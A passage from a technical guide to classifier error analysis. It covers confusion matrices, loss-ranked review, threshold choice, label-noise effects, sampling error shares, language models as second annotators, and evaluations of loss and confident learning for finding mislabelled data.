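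*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook", among the ImageNet class pairs that are essentially duplicates. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) looked at pairs for which annotators often accept both labels, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". Accuracy on some of these pairs was low, and newer models had hardly improved it. So if one off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix stays high while the others fall as models improve, that cell is a good candidate for inspection.

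On other pairs of classes, a strong classifier was accurate even though people accepted either label. Perhaps it had picked up traces of how the pictures were collected. If so, an almost empty cell in the confusion matrix can also mean that the classifier is using a distinction nobody could put into words.

*Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), from a project that sorts images of document pages into categories, turns this into a rule that if several different models confuse the same two categories, the labelled data for that pair should be checked for pages that could belong to either. Where a category is large enough, the project removes pages that mix the features of several categories. I would be wary of removing them from held-out data, since real pages will still mix features.

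 Taking them out improves the matrix without improving the classifier.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Multilingual Named Entity Recognition* describes a real case that required several views of the errors. The classifier reads German text from Wikipedia and decides whether each word or piece of a word begins or continues the name of a person, an organisation or a location, or belongs to no name. Average loss was highest, at 0.66, for pieces that begin an organisation's name, compared with 0.03 for text outside names. The confusion matrix showed that the classifier often mislabelled these pieces as continuations. On their own, these two results could simply mean that the distinction is hard to make.

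The sentences with the highest total loss showed that some of the labels were wrong. An automated process had labelled "United Nations" as part of a person's name and "8. Juli", a date, as part of an organisation's. Parentheses also had a fairly high average loss, about 0.3, and some examples showed that the process treated parentheses and their contents as part of the name. It labelled all of "Hama (Unternehmen)" as an organisation, although "Unternehmen" is only the German word for "company", added to explain what Hama is.

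The classifier had learned the rule well enough to get that example right, with losses of about 0.01. The confusion matrix therefore counted it as correct, and it would have been near the bottom of a list ranked from highest loss. Averaging the losses for each piece of text led to its discovery. Anyone who used this classifier to extract company names would get the explanations as well.

### Moving the threshold

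The screening classifier predicts "positive" at a probability of one half, but nothing forces that choice. Suppose 200 healthy people have a positive probability between 0.30 and 0.50. If the threshold drops to 0.30, the classifier catches all 40 patients it used to miss and raises 200 more false alarms:

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 40 | 0 |
| False alarms | 60 | 260 |
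| Accuracy | 99% | 97.4% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 50% | 28% |

The losses stay the same, because they depend only on the probabilities. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, every mistake ranks above every correct prediction, but this no longer holds at 0.30. The 40 patients are now correct predictions with losses of 0.80 or more, and they rank above the 200 new false alarms, whose losses are between 0.36 and 0.69. Anyone who wants to read the mistakes has to select them using the threshold the classifier will use, and then sort them by loss.

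The losses also help show which mistakes a different threshold can fix. The 40 misses were close to the threshold. The 60 original false alarms all have a positive probability above 99.4%, so a threshold high enough to remove them would probably miss many real patients. A person needs to look at those 60. As *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, models can make entirely different predictions and still get the same aggregate score. Another classifier could even have the same confusion matrix but give each of the 40 missed patients a probability of 0.01, and lowering its threshold to 0.30 would catch none of them.

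A single score can hide the choice of threshold. One data scientist told Cabrera and colleagues that managers often based decisions on a high F1 score, though clients needed different trade-offs between precision and recall. F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. It is 0.55 at the original threshold, and would still be 0.55 if the classifier had missed only 10 of the 100 patients and raised 140 false alarms.

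### Wrong labels in both views

Wrong labels can make a good classifier look poor. Suppose a perfect classifier screens the same 10,000 people, but the labellers recorded 10 of the 100 patients as healthy and 50 of the 9,900 healthy people as patients. Only 0.6% of the labels are wrong. The matrix has 140 recorded positives, and the classifier classifies 90 of them as positive, so its recall appears to be 64%.

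*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the general relation, in which the matrix for the recorded labels is the product of the matrix for the true labels and a label noise matrix. Written out for one cell:

N(j, k) = the sum over all true classes i of P(i, j) × C(i, k)

Here C(i, k) is the number of examples of true class i that the classifier predicts as k, P(i, j) is the chance that a labeller records class i as j, and N(j, k) is the expected count in the observed matrix. For the apparent misses above, the formula gives 50/9,900 × 9,900 = 50. It assumes that, within a true class, wrong labels are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Systematic label errors break that assumption if the classifier has learned them.

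With a good estimate of P, you can often work backwards to the true counts, but you still won't know which labels are wrong. The ranked list can help you find them. If the perfect classifier is also confident, the 60 examples with wrong labels take the top 60 places. Wrong labels also distort the list, because they would push an imperfect classifier's real mistakes further down.

Label errors can affect a single class much more than the overall error rate suggests. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists help check the 13,450 ImageNet validation images of wild animals. They found wrong labels on 12% of the images, and on more than 90% in some classes. A classifier that identified every animal correctly would have a recall below 10% on those classes.

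Correcting labels only among the apparent mistakes biases the resulting metrics. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed their classifier's 676 apparent mistakes, its accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. It could hardly have fallen, because they did not review the predictions already counted as correct. In the original screening example, suppose a review finds that 30 of the 60 false alarms were real patients. Recall rises from 60% to 69% and precision from 50% to 75%. But if another 20 patients are among the 9,840 people whom both the labellers and the classifier called negative, recall falls back to 60%. Those 20 may have some of the lowest losses in the dataset, and a random sample of 500 of the 9,840 would include only about one of them.

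## Inspecting the examples, counting causes and acting on them

Once you have chosen examples from the top of the high-loss list or from one cell of the confusion matrix, you read them, write down what went wrong with each one, and count how often each cause occurs. Ng considers 10 mistakes very few, and says that about 20 give a rough sense of the main sources of error, about 50 a good sense and about 100 a very good one. Some people read 500, but Ng has rarely seen anyone go past 1,000. These numbers assume a task that people do well, such as recognising cats, because readers who can't do the task will struggle to work out why the classifier failed. A good classifier needs a lot of data to produce 100 mistakes, about 2,000 examples at an error rate of 5%.

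### Reading and tallying

Readers should decide what the right label is before they see the recorded label or the prediction, because it is easy to agree with a suggested answer. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators rechecked disputed ImageNet pictures with four unattributed suggestions beside each, in random order: the original label, the project's new label and the predictions of two models. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, from the same research group, acknowledges that even anonymous suggestions may influence people. But suggestions also help people notice things they would have missed, since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. A reasonable compromise is to write down an answer before looking at the suggestions.

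It helps to let reviewers answer "unsure" as well as "right" or "wrong". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an audit of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. Over about two years, seven student volunteers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each document fitted its category. The project lead then reviewed every "no", every "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers, which could reveal volunteers who said "yes" too easily.

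A second reviewer can show how much the counts depend on individual judgment. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers each took half of each dataset, then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether a translation was correct in 9.1% of cases in one dataset and 7% in the other, and about whether the English was ambiguous in 10.2% and 13%. They settled all of these disagreements by discussion. Larson and Leach measured agreement on 1,500 documents and got a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests labeling the test data twice and scoring one set of labels against the other to estimate human accuracy, which can then be compared with the classifier's.

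To record the causes of the mistakes, Ng uses a spreadsheet with a row for each image, a column for each kind of mistake and a column for comments, such as "Unusual pitbull color". You can add columns as you go. If you notice after a dozen images that many have an Instagram filter, you can add a column for filters and recheck the earlier images. An image can have ticks in several columns, so the percentages may add up to more than 100. In Ng's example, 8% of the misclassified images show dogs, 43% show big cats such as lions, and 61% are blurry.

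The definitions will probably change too. The annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* began by labelling every object they could find. They kept finding objects a few dozen pixels across that were recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The project changed the rule to label only objects that stand out at first sight, and annotators later rechecked finished pictures against the final guidelines.

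A category can look clear and still mean different things to different readers. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, tested this with ten people who had built systems that answer questions about a passage of text. The participants read a published error analysis of one such system, BiDAF, and used a search tool, also called Errudite, to find all the errors in the published categories. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the system picks out roughly the right words but too many or too few of them. The participants rated their confidence that they had reproduced it at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their versions covered anything from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One person allowed up to two extra or missing words at each end, while another required a high overlap with the right answer. So a column headed "night" needs a rule that someone else could apply, such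 as "taken between sunset and sunrise".

### Why the top of the list gives the wrong shares

Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 10,000 validation images wrong, an error rate of 6%. You read the 100 mistakes with the highest losses and another 100 drawn at random from all 600. This is an invented tally in which no image fits two rows:

| Kind of mistake | Top 100 by loss | 100 random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
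| Wrong label | 50 | 10 |
| Night image | 15 | 45 |
| Anything else | 35 | 45 |

The classifier typically assigns the recorded label of a night image a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, for a loss of 0.9 to 1.6. When a clear image has a wrong label, the classifier is almost certain of another class, and the loss is above 5. Wrongly labeled images are therefore concentrated at the top of the list, though there are far more night images among the 600.

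This matters when you decide what to work on. As in Ng's dog example, the most accuracy you can gain by fixing one kind of mistake is its share of all errors times the error rate. For night images, the random sample gives 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 percentage points. If you mistook the top of the list for a fair sample, you would get 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points, and might well decide that night images weren't worth a month's work.

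The random sample has a margin of error. For a share p among n random mistakes, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 100, the interval is 35% to 55%, so the possible gain is between 2.1 and 3.3 points. With only 20 random mistakes, nine of them night images, the interval would be 23% to 67%, which is about what Ng means by a rough sense. No such interval applies to the 15 night images in the top 100, or to a count from the top 200, because neither set is a random sample.

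Wu and colleagues found that ten papers with error analyses each examined between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total, and they consider such samples too small to be representative. The low percentage is not itself a problem, though, because precision depends almost entirely on how many errors you read. A random 100 out of 60,000 errors would give nearly the same confidence interval as a random 100 out of 600.

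The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the readers. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from a sample of 16,000 documents that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting documents that fit several categories. When their team read the whole training set, they found 8.97%. The gap is about twice the sampling error of the first estimate. They suggest that people who read a whole category see more of its borderline cases, and that some patterns are only noticeable after reading many documents. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", but were more common in the second.

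The list can still improve the estimate. In the invented tally, wrong labels make up an estimated 10% of the mistakes in the random sample, with an interval of 4% to 16%, or 25 to 95 images across all the mistakes. The top of the list already contains 50 wrongly labeled images, so the total must be at least 50.

The best approach is to read three samples side by side: perhaps 100 examples with the highest losses, 100 random mistakes, and 100 random examples from the half of the dataset with the lowest losses. At Ng's pace of a minute each, that takes five hours. The highest-loss examples quickly reveal wrong labels, broken files and confident mistakes. The random mistakes show how common each cause is. The low-loss examples can reveal faults that the classifier has learned to reproduce. For example, RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach audited, includes pages that contain only a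 notice that the image is not available online, and most of them have the label "advertisement". The test set has 54 such pages, and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. Most of these predictions match the recorded label, so they count as correct and presumably have a low loss.

If none of the 100 low-loss examples has a wrong label, the true share of wrong labels could still be as high as 3%, by a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the sample size). In the half of the dataset that you sampled, that would be 150 images. It also helps to shuffle the three samples together before reading, so that reviewers don't check the high-loss examples more strictly than the others.

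### From an impression to a tested claim

Finding out whether the classifier is worse at night requires counting its correct predictions as well as its mistakes. In the invented example, night images make up 45% of the mistakes. If 4,500 of the 10,000 images were taken at night, the error rate would be 6% both by night and by day. If only 2,000 were, it would be 13.5% by night and 4.1% by day.

Four of Wu and colleagues' ten participants believed that distractors misled BiDAF, so that when asked for a person, for example, it would pick the wrong person from the passage. This theory failed the check. BiDAF did choose the wrong name, date or other item of the right type in 192 cases, 5.7% of all its errors. But it was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was an item of this sort, and on 79% when the passage contained others of the same type. Participants who had believed the theory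 dropped or revised it after seeing figures like these.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the distractor in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF switched to the right answer in 91 cases. In 56 it chose another wrong answer, usually of the same type, and in 45 it still chose the same place in the text, which now held the symbol. So distractors don't make the system much less accurate overall, but they seem to cause a good share of these errors. Counting mistakes alone could not have shown this difference. However, an edit can change more than intended, which worried a few participants.

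With images, the test might go like this:

1. State the claim so that it could turn out false: "The error rate is higher on photographs taken between sunset and sunrise than on photographs taken by day."
2. Collect new photographs of both kinds, from the same places and cameras if possible, and label them without looking at the predictions.
3. Measure both error rates and the uncertainty of the difference.

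Suppose the classifier gets 27 of 200 new night photographs wrong and 8 of 200 new day photographs. The difference is 9.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 15, so the claim that the classifier does worse at night holds up, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The photographs should be new because the claim came from looking at the old ones. Someone who looks at 100 mistakes and considers dozens of properties will find a few that look unusually common by chance. Groups that an algorithm proposes and a person names should also be checked on new data, for the same reason.

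Matching the places and cameras also matters. If all the night images came from one cheap camera, the errors might be due to the camera rather than the darkness. Darkening some of the day photographs would roughly correspond to Wu and colleagues' edits.

### Acting on the findings

Preprocessing faults are the ones to fix first, because fixing one can change the loss of every example that passed through the faulty step. The examples then need to be ranked by loss again, and some of the other findings may disappear.

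For most other causes, MIT's slides suggest a remedy. They recommend correcting the label if it is wrong, and removing the example if it belongs to no class, or adding an "other" class if there are many like it. If the example resembles nothing in the training data, they recommend collecting more like it, unless nothing similar will turn up in use. To check whether the type of model is at fault, they suggest adding many copies of similar examples to the training data, retraining, and seeing whether the classifier now gets the example right. If it still fails, a different type of model or better input features may help more than new data.

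Correcting labels isn't always urgent. In one of Ng's examples, a classifier has a 10% error rate, of which wrong labels account for 0.6 percentage points. Fixing them would hardly change any decision. Once the error rate falls to 2%, the same 0.6 points make up 30% of the apparent errors, and a team can no longer tell a good change from a bad one. Ng advises making the same corrections to the test set, so that the team is judged by the standard it worked towards. Checking only the labels of misclassified examples is quicker but biases the measured accuracy.

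Sometimes the labelling rule needs to change. RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its categories, and pictures of bank cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach sampled each category, found that cheques made up 8.8% of the budget documents and 3.8% of the invoices, and assigned all cheques to "budget". The choice is partly arbitrary, but it means two people can give the same cheque the same label. Changing the rule also means relabelling the training, validation and test sets, which is a lot of work if the decision comes late.

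Collecting data costs more, so the benefit is worth estimating first. MIT's slides suggest retraining with part of the group left out and extrapolating from the change in error rate. Suppose the error rate on night images is 20% with 500 night images in the training set, 16% with 1,000 and 13.5% with all 2,000. Another doubling might bring it down to about 11%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 validation images were taken at night, that would remove about 50 of the 270 night mistakes and raise accuracy by half a point, compared with 2.7 points from fixing all of them.

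### How reading wears out a validation set

Each round of fixes targets mistakes found in the validation set, so the classifier gradually gets better at those images than at new ones of the same kind, and the validation score becomes too optimistic. This is overfitting even if the classifier never trains on a validation image, because people chose the fixes by looking at those images.

Ng's remedy is to split the validation set in two and read only one part. With 5,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, Ng would put a random 500 into an "Eyeball" set, which would contain about 100 mistakes to read. The other 4,500 form a "Blackbox" set, which the team uses to measure error and choose between versions but never reads. If the error rate after some months is 12% on the Eyeball set and 17% on the Blackbox set, the team has overfitted the Eyeball set, because chance alone would rarely produce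 a gap that large with sets of this size. The team should then move examples into the Eyeball set from the Blackbox set or collect new ones.

Choosing between versions gradually overfits to the Blackbox set too, though more slowly, so the team still needs a test set. Ng says a team can measure its progress on the test set every week, as long as it doesn't use the results to make any decisions, including whether to go back to last week's version.

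An Eyeball set with 100 mistakes is too small for comparing high-loss mistakes with random ones, because both samples would be the same 100 images. You can instead read all 100 and get the correct share for each cause. The comparison starts to be useful with several hundred mistakes. An Eyeball set of 5,000 would contain about 300 at an error rate of 6%. The high-loss list should come from the Eyeball set alone, because sorting the whole validation set and reading the top would also show you the hardest examples in the Blackbox set.

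### Language models as second readers

A language model can read thousands of examples in the time a person needs for a hundred, but it also makes mistakes, and its error rate varies a lot by task.

Brunello and colleagues asked models whether each logic translation was correct, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "?". Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three they tried, rejected only about 3% of the correct translations in the FOLIO dataset. It answered "yes" for around half of the items, and over 97% of those were right. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) describes a search for wrong brand names in 500 Amazon listings. The language model found 84% of them, and 83% of the listings it flagged were wrong. A simple rule that flagged any listing whose title lacked the manufacturer's name found every wrong brand, but only 56% of its flags were right. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares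 GPT-5-mini's verdicts on 1,853 answers to factual questions with human labels. The model accepted 4 of 873 wrong answers and rejected 83 of 980 right ones. Many of those 83 were hedged or incompletely worded.

| Test | Wrong items accepted | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brunello and colleagues, logic translations (FOLIO) | under 5% | about 3% |
| *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, brand names | 16% | about 17% |
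| *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, factual answers | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The result in the last row probably looks better than it should, because the researchers started with 2,000 answers and dropped those that the model first rejected and then accepted on a second pass.

Even a good reader can produce mostly false alarms when wrong labels are rare. At the rates in the last row, a model checking 10,000 examples, 100 of them with wrong labels, would flag nearly all of the 100 along with about 840 correct labels, so only one flag in nine or ten would be right. Among the top 100 by loss in the invented tally, where half the labels are wrong, it would flag about 50 wrong labels and 4 correct ones. In practice it would do somewhat worse on the high-loss examples, because the correctly labelled ones tend to be hard for any reader. But a language model still looks much more useful for checking a high-loss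 list than for checking a whole dataset.

Some of the apparent errors are differences of opinion. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether sources supported claims. They agreed with one human annotator on 90–95% of claims and with another on 80–90%, though the annotators labelled different samples, so the comparison isn't exact. On 49 claims that both annotators labelled, they agreed on only 88%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the more lenient annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

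Disputed cases are the hardest to judge, and they are where people most want another opinion. In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol settled disagreements between two other models about which abilities a task required. On 71 of these tasks, chosen to include many strong disagreements, its agreement with a human had a kappa of only 0.58. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators rechecked ImageNet pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. In about half of the cases, they adopted its answer or added it to their own. Annotators may accept newer models' answers more often, but at a rate of one half, a person has to look at each picture.

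This evidence suggests that the best use of a language model is to choose which examples people read first. Brunello and colleagues simulated a perfect human reviewer who read the items marked "?" first and then those marked "no". This reviewer had to read about 20% of FOLIO to bring it to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% when reading in random order. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the reduction in reading would be smaller.

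There is less evidence on whether language models can sort errors by cause. *CLEAR* (2025) presents a tool that does this. In its user study, 12 people said how useful they found the tool, which can't show how many of the causes it listed were real.

Brunello and colleagues advise testing a model on a small sample before using it on a new dataset. *amc* (2025), which describes a language model that sorts astronomy papers by telescope mission, recommends about 100 examples whose labels several people have agreed on. You can use the same sample to measure how often a single human reader is wrong, a rate people often assume is zero. A random 100 may contain too few wrong labels to be useful. If there are ten and the model misses one, its true miss rate could be anything from under 1% to over 40%. You can get more wrong labels by taking half of the sample from the top of the high-loss list, as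 long as you report the model's error rates on correct and wrong labels separately.

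## How well high loss finds wrong labels

Searching for wrong labels by reading the highest-loss examples first can fail in two ways. Correct labels can crowd the top of the list and waste the reviewer's time, and wrong labels can rank so low that nobody reaches them. Reading the top of the list is enough to count the correct labels there. Finding out how many wrong labels are further down requires checking the rest of the dataset too, which few projects have the resources to do.

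### Reviews, tweets and street scenes

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested directly how well high loss finds wrong labels in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They took DeBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text, trained it further on one dataset at a time, and sorted the held-out examples by loss. Two of the held-out sets were 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and 25,000 product reviews from Amazon. The labels (positive or negative, plus neutral for Amazon) come from the reviewers' own ratings. One IMDB review recommends the film but is labeled "negative".

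Five paid crowd workers read each suspicious review, and its label counted as wrong unless at least three of them agreed with the label. Under an earlier study's procedure, workers spent about 5 seconds on each review and agreed with each other on the Amazon reviews barely more than chance (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.01). After Chong and colleagues added an entry test and hidden questions with known answers, among other changes, the kappa rose to 0.56 and the workers' verdicts matched those of experts on 72 of 100 reviews, up from 52.

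The rival method was confident learning, which flags about as many labels as it estimates to be wrong. At every step down a ranking, you can calculate the precision and recall for wrong labels. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is 1 if every wrong label comes before every correct one. For a random order, it roughly equals the share of wrong labels in the dataset. These are the areas that Chong and colleagues found:

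| Dataset | Confident learning | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Legal documents | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Words in tweets, 5% wrong labels | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Words in tweets, 20% wrong labels | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs, 5% wrong labels | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The figures for IMDB and Amazon cover only the top of each ranking, and their recall is calculated by assuming that 5% of the labels are wrong. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Confident learning flagged 1,310 IMDB reviews, and the workers rejected the labels of 541 (41%). They rejected 896 (68%) of the labels on the 1,310 reviews with the highest losses, but agreed on a replacement for only 323 of those 896. The other 573 had no majority for any label, so many may be mixed reviews rather than mislabeled ones.

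Most of the advantage over confident learning seems to come from the classifier. The losses came from DeBERTa, but the confident learning results for the reviews came from FastText, a much simpler model that averages numerical representations of the words. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to DeBERTa's probabilities, it flagged 316 IMDB reviews, almost exactly the same ones as the 316 with the highest losses. About 87% of them had wrong labels. On Amazon, the two sets of reviews overlapped less, and the 381 with the highest losses included 291 wrong labels, compared with 260 for confident learning. The result is therefore good evidence for using a strong classifier, but much weaker evidence that sorting by loss beats confident learning.

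Experiments often create wrong labels by replacing correct ones at random, which makes the wrong labels too easy to find. For the tweets, Chong and colleagues used mistakes people had made. Experts had labelled each word with its part of speech, and a crowd had later labelled the same words, so the crowd's disagreements with the experts served as the wrong labels. The next table shows the Wasserstein distance between the losses of the wrong labels and those of the correct ones. This is the average distance you would have to shift one set of losses to turn it into the other.

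| Source of the wrong labels | Tweets | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Random replacement that follows typical class confusions | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Scattered answers that contradict the experts | 4.02 | – |
| All such answers from a few workers | 3.44 | – |
| The crowd's majority answer | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors that workers confirmed | – | 2.67 |

People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous words, where the classifier is also unsure, and some of their mistakes are systematic. Both effects lower the loss on wrong labels. The crowd's majority answers were wrong for about 20% of the words. When Chong and colleagues read that many words from the top of the list, 47% of them had wrong labels. Reading twice as many found only 64% of the wrong labels. The real errors on IMDB may overlap in loss with the correct labels even more than the table suggests, because the workers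 checked only reviews that one of the methods had picked.

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) tests this on object detection, where a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. A box's loss depends on both its class and its position. On street scenes with artificial label errors, the loss identified the errors with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. But on the original labels of four public datasets, only 11.5% to 47.5% of the 200 highest-loss boxes revealed an error.

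On two of those datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, correctly labelled objects that the model had mistaken for background made up much of the top 200. The most common labelling error in both was a missing box, but the top 200 contained hardly any of these. Schubert and colleagues then ranked only the places where the model had predicted an object and the labels had no matching box. Precision rose from 24.5% to 61% on COCO and from 11.5% to 71.5% on Pascal VOC. On a company's pictures of car parts, it was 97%. Ranking each cell of the confusion matrix separately helped in the same way with the missed patients in the screening example.

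### Confident learning and the cut-off

A sorted list does not come with a stopping point. MIT's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents this as the objection to sorting by loss, since nobody knows where the wrong labels end without checking by hand. Someone who reads the list anyway can stop when the errors thin out, as Howard did with the bears. But a program that removes wrong labels automatically needs a number, and confident learning supplies one. Here is how it works on ten invented pictures, six labelled "cow" and four labelled "fox":

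1. Get out-of-sample probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives the "cow" pictures a cow probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the "fox" pictures a fox probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.
2. Give each class a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the examples with that recorded label. The thresholds are 0.68 for cow and 0.65 for fox.
3. Count each picture under the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes do, use the most probable one, and if none does, skip the picture.
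4. Scale each row of counts so that it adds up to the number of pictures with that recorded label.
5. Add up the counts off the diagonal to estimate the number of wrong labels, and flag that many examples, starting with the lowest margin.

Step 3 gives this matrix:

| Recorded label | Counted as cow | Counted as fox | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The skipped picture has a cow probability of 0.6 and a fox probability of 0.4, and neither reaches its threshold. Scaling the first row from five pictures to six turns 4 and 1 into 4.8 and 1.2. The estimate is therefore 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 wrong labels, or 22%. You would round this to two and flag the "cow" picture with a margin of −0.8 and the "fox" picture with a margin of −0.6.

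*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes another version of the last step, which selects the examples with the lowest probability of the recorded label within each class. This is the high-loss list, split by label and with a cut-off.

The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is less confident about some classes than others. If it seldom gives any fox a probability above 0.6 of being a fox, the threshold for fox will be low, and the method can still count foxes labelled as cows. The thresholds also keep some hard examples out of the count. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the recorded labels of two pictures a probability of 0.05 each. For the first picture, it gives 0.90 to one other class. For the second, it spreads the remaining probability over several classes. Both pictures have a loss of 3.00, but only the first is likely to count as a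 wrong label.

Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an example's true class. In MIT's example, people label many boars as pigs, but nobody labels a missile as a pig. The assumption makes it possible to tell a classifier's mistakes from the labellers' mistakes. Under it, the method provably finds exactly the wrong labels, even with fairly inaccurate probabilities, as long as most examples of each class are labelled correctly. The assumption is only an approximation, since a boar standing in a muddy farmyard is surely more likely to be labelled a pig than one charging through a forest.

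### What the searches missed

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to search ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. Crowd workers checked the flagged labels, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. For images, they could choose the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The share of flagged labels that were wrong averaged 51% and ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. Across the ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong.

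Some of the errors confirmed in the earlier study were doubtful. Chong and colleagues had to tighten its crowd procedure, and when their own workers rechecked the flagged IMDB reviews, the number of wrong labels fell from 725 to 541.

Northcutt and colleagues also checked ImageNet for label errors that the search had missed. Experts examined one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from nearly every class, spending about a minute on each. They found fault with the labels of 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's validation images were unflagged, the missed errors far outnumber the ones found, and including them raises the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

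By these figures, confident learning found only about a quarter of the faulty labels. Most of the ones it missed were on images where both the recorded label and a second label were correct. Among images where the recorded label was wrong and the classifier's best alternative was correct, it found about 40%.

The review of RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned documents, makes such estimates unnecessary because volunteers checked every label. Larson and Leach report that 10.5% of the 400,000 labels are wrong, from 1.5% of the resumes to 31% of the letters. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 4,719 labels (11.8%) are either wrong or ones that the reviewers remained unsure about. The figures below count both kinds as wrong. Larson and Leach trained eleven kinds of classifier on the original training labels and tried several ways of using their predictions to find the wrong test labels:

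| Pages to read | Share of the test set | Pages with a wrong label | Share of wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by confident learning | 2.2–6.6% | 39.7–57.1% | 10.5–22.8% |
| All misclassified pages | 5.2–11.3% | 38.3–53.3% | 23.5–38.4% |
| The 4,719 with the lowest label-quality score | 11.8% | 34.5–40.0% | 34.5–40.0% |

In the last row, precision and recall are equal because the number of pages read equals the number of wrong labels. The label-quality score comes from the Cleanlab software. Larson and Leach don't give its formula, but they used the default settings, and the usual default score is the probability of the recorded label. If that's the score they used, the figures in the last row are exactly those for the high-loss list.

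On that reading, the list is about three times as good as random picking at finding wrong labels, but someone who read 4,719 pages would still have missed at least 60% of them. Confident learning gave a misleading cut-off. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, so a team that trusted the estimate would have stopped after finding less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Among 13 language models that Chong and colleagues tried on the tweets, those with a lower average loss were much better at finding wrong labels. On RVL-CDIP, though, a better classifier didn't help much. The least accurate, SqueezeNet, had 39.9% of the wrong labels among its 4,719 lowest-scored pages, and the most accurate, LayoutLMv3, had 39.1%. With confident learning, LayoutLMv3 found the fewest wrong labels of any classifier.

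### How wrong labels get a low loss

The classifiers had not trained on the test pages, so they could not have memorised those labels. They could have learned some of them from near-duplicates in the training set, which exist for 35% of the test pages. But only 12% of the letters have a near-duplicate there, so this can't be the main reason confident learning found just 12% of the wrong labels among the letters.

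A more general explanation is that the wrong labels follow the same patterns in the training and test sets. Cross-entropy training rewards a classifier for giving each label a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier has learned these shares perfectly for a set of inputs that it can't tell apart:

| Recorded labels in the set | Loss with the correct label | Loss with a wrong label |
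|---|---|---|
| 80% correct, the rest spread over nine classes | 0.22 | 3.81 |
| 80% correct, the rest all in one class | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% correct, the rest all in one class | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% correct, the rest all in one class | 1.61 | 0.22 |

When mistakes are scattered, wrong labels have much higher losses than correct ones. Schubert and colleagues prove a version of this result for labels that flip at random, regardless of what the picture shows. The gap shrinks when the mistakes all go to one class, and it disappears when they are as common as correct labels. In the last row, the correct labels have the higher losses, so a person reading from the top of the list would find the few correct labels and might mistakenly change them.

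A dataset can have mostly correct labels and still contain sets of inputs like the one in the last row. In RVL-CDIP, the reviewers recategorized 3,878 pages labelled "letter", 84% of them as memos. Only about one memo in eight is labelled "letter", so a classifier that treated all memos alike would give those mislabelled memos a high loss. Where it gives them a low loss, it is presumably using a feature that distinguishes them from other memos, such as one company's layout or the identification codes on the pages.

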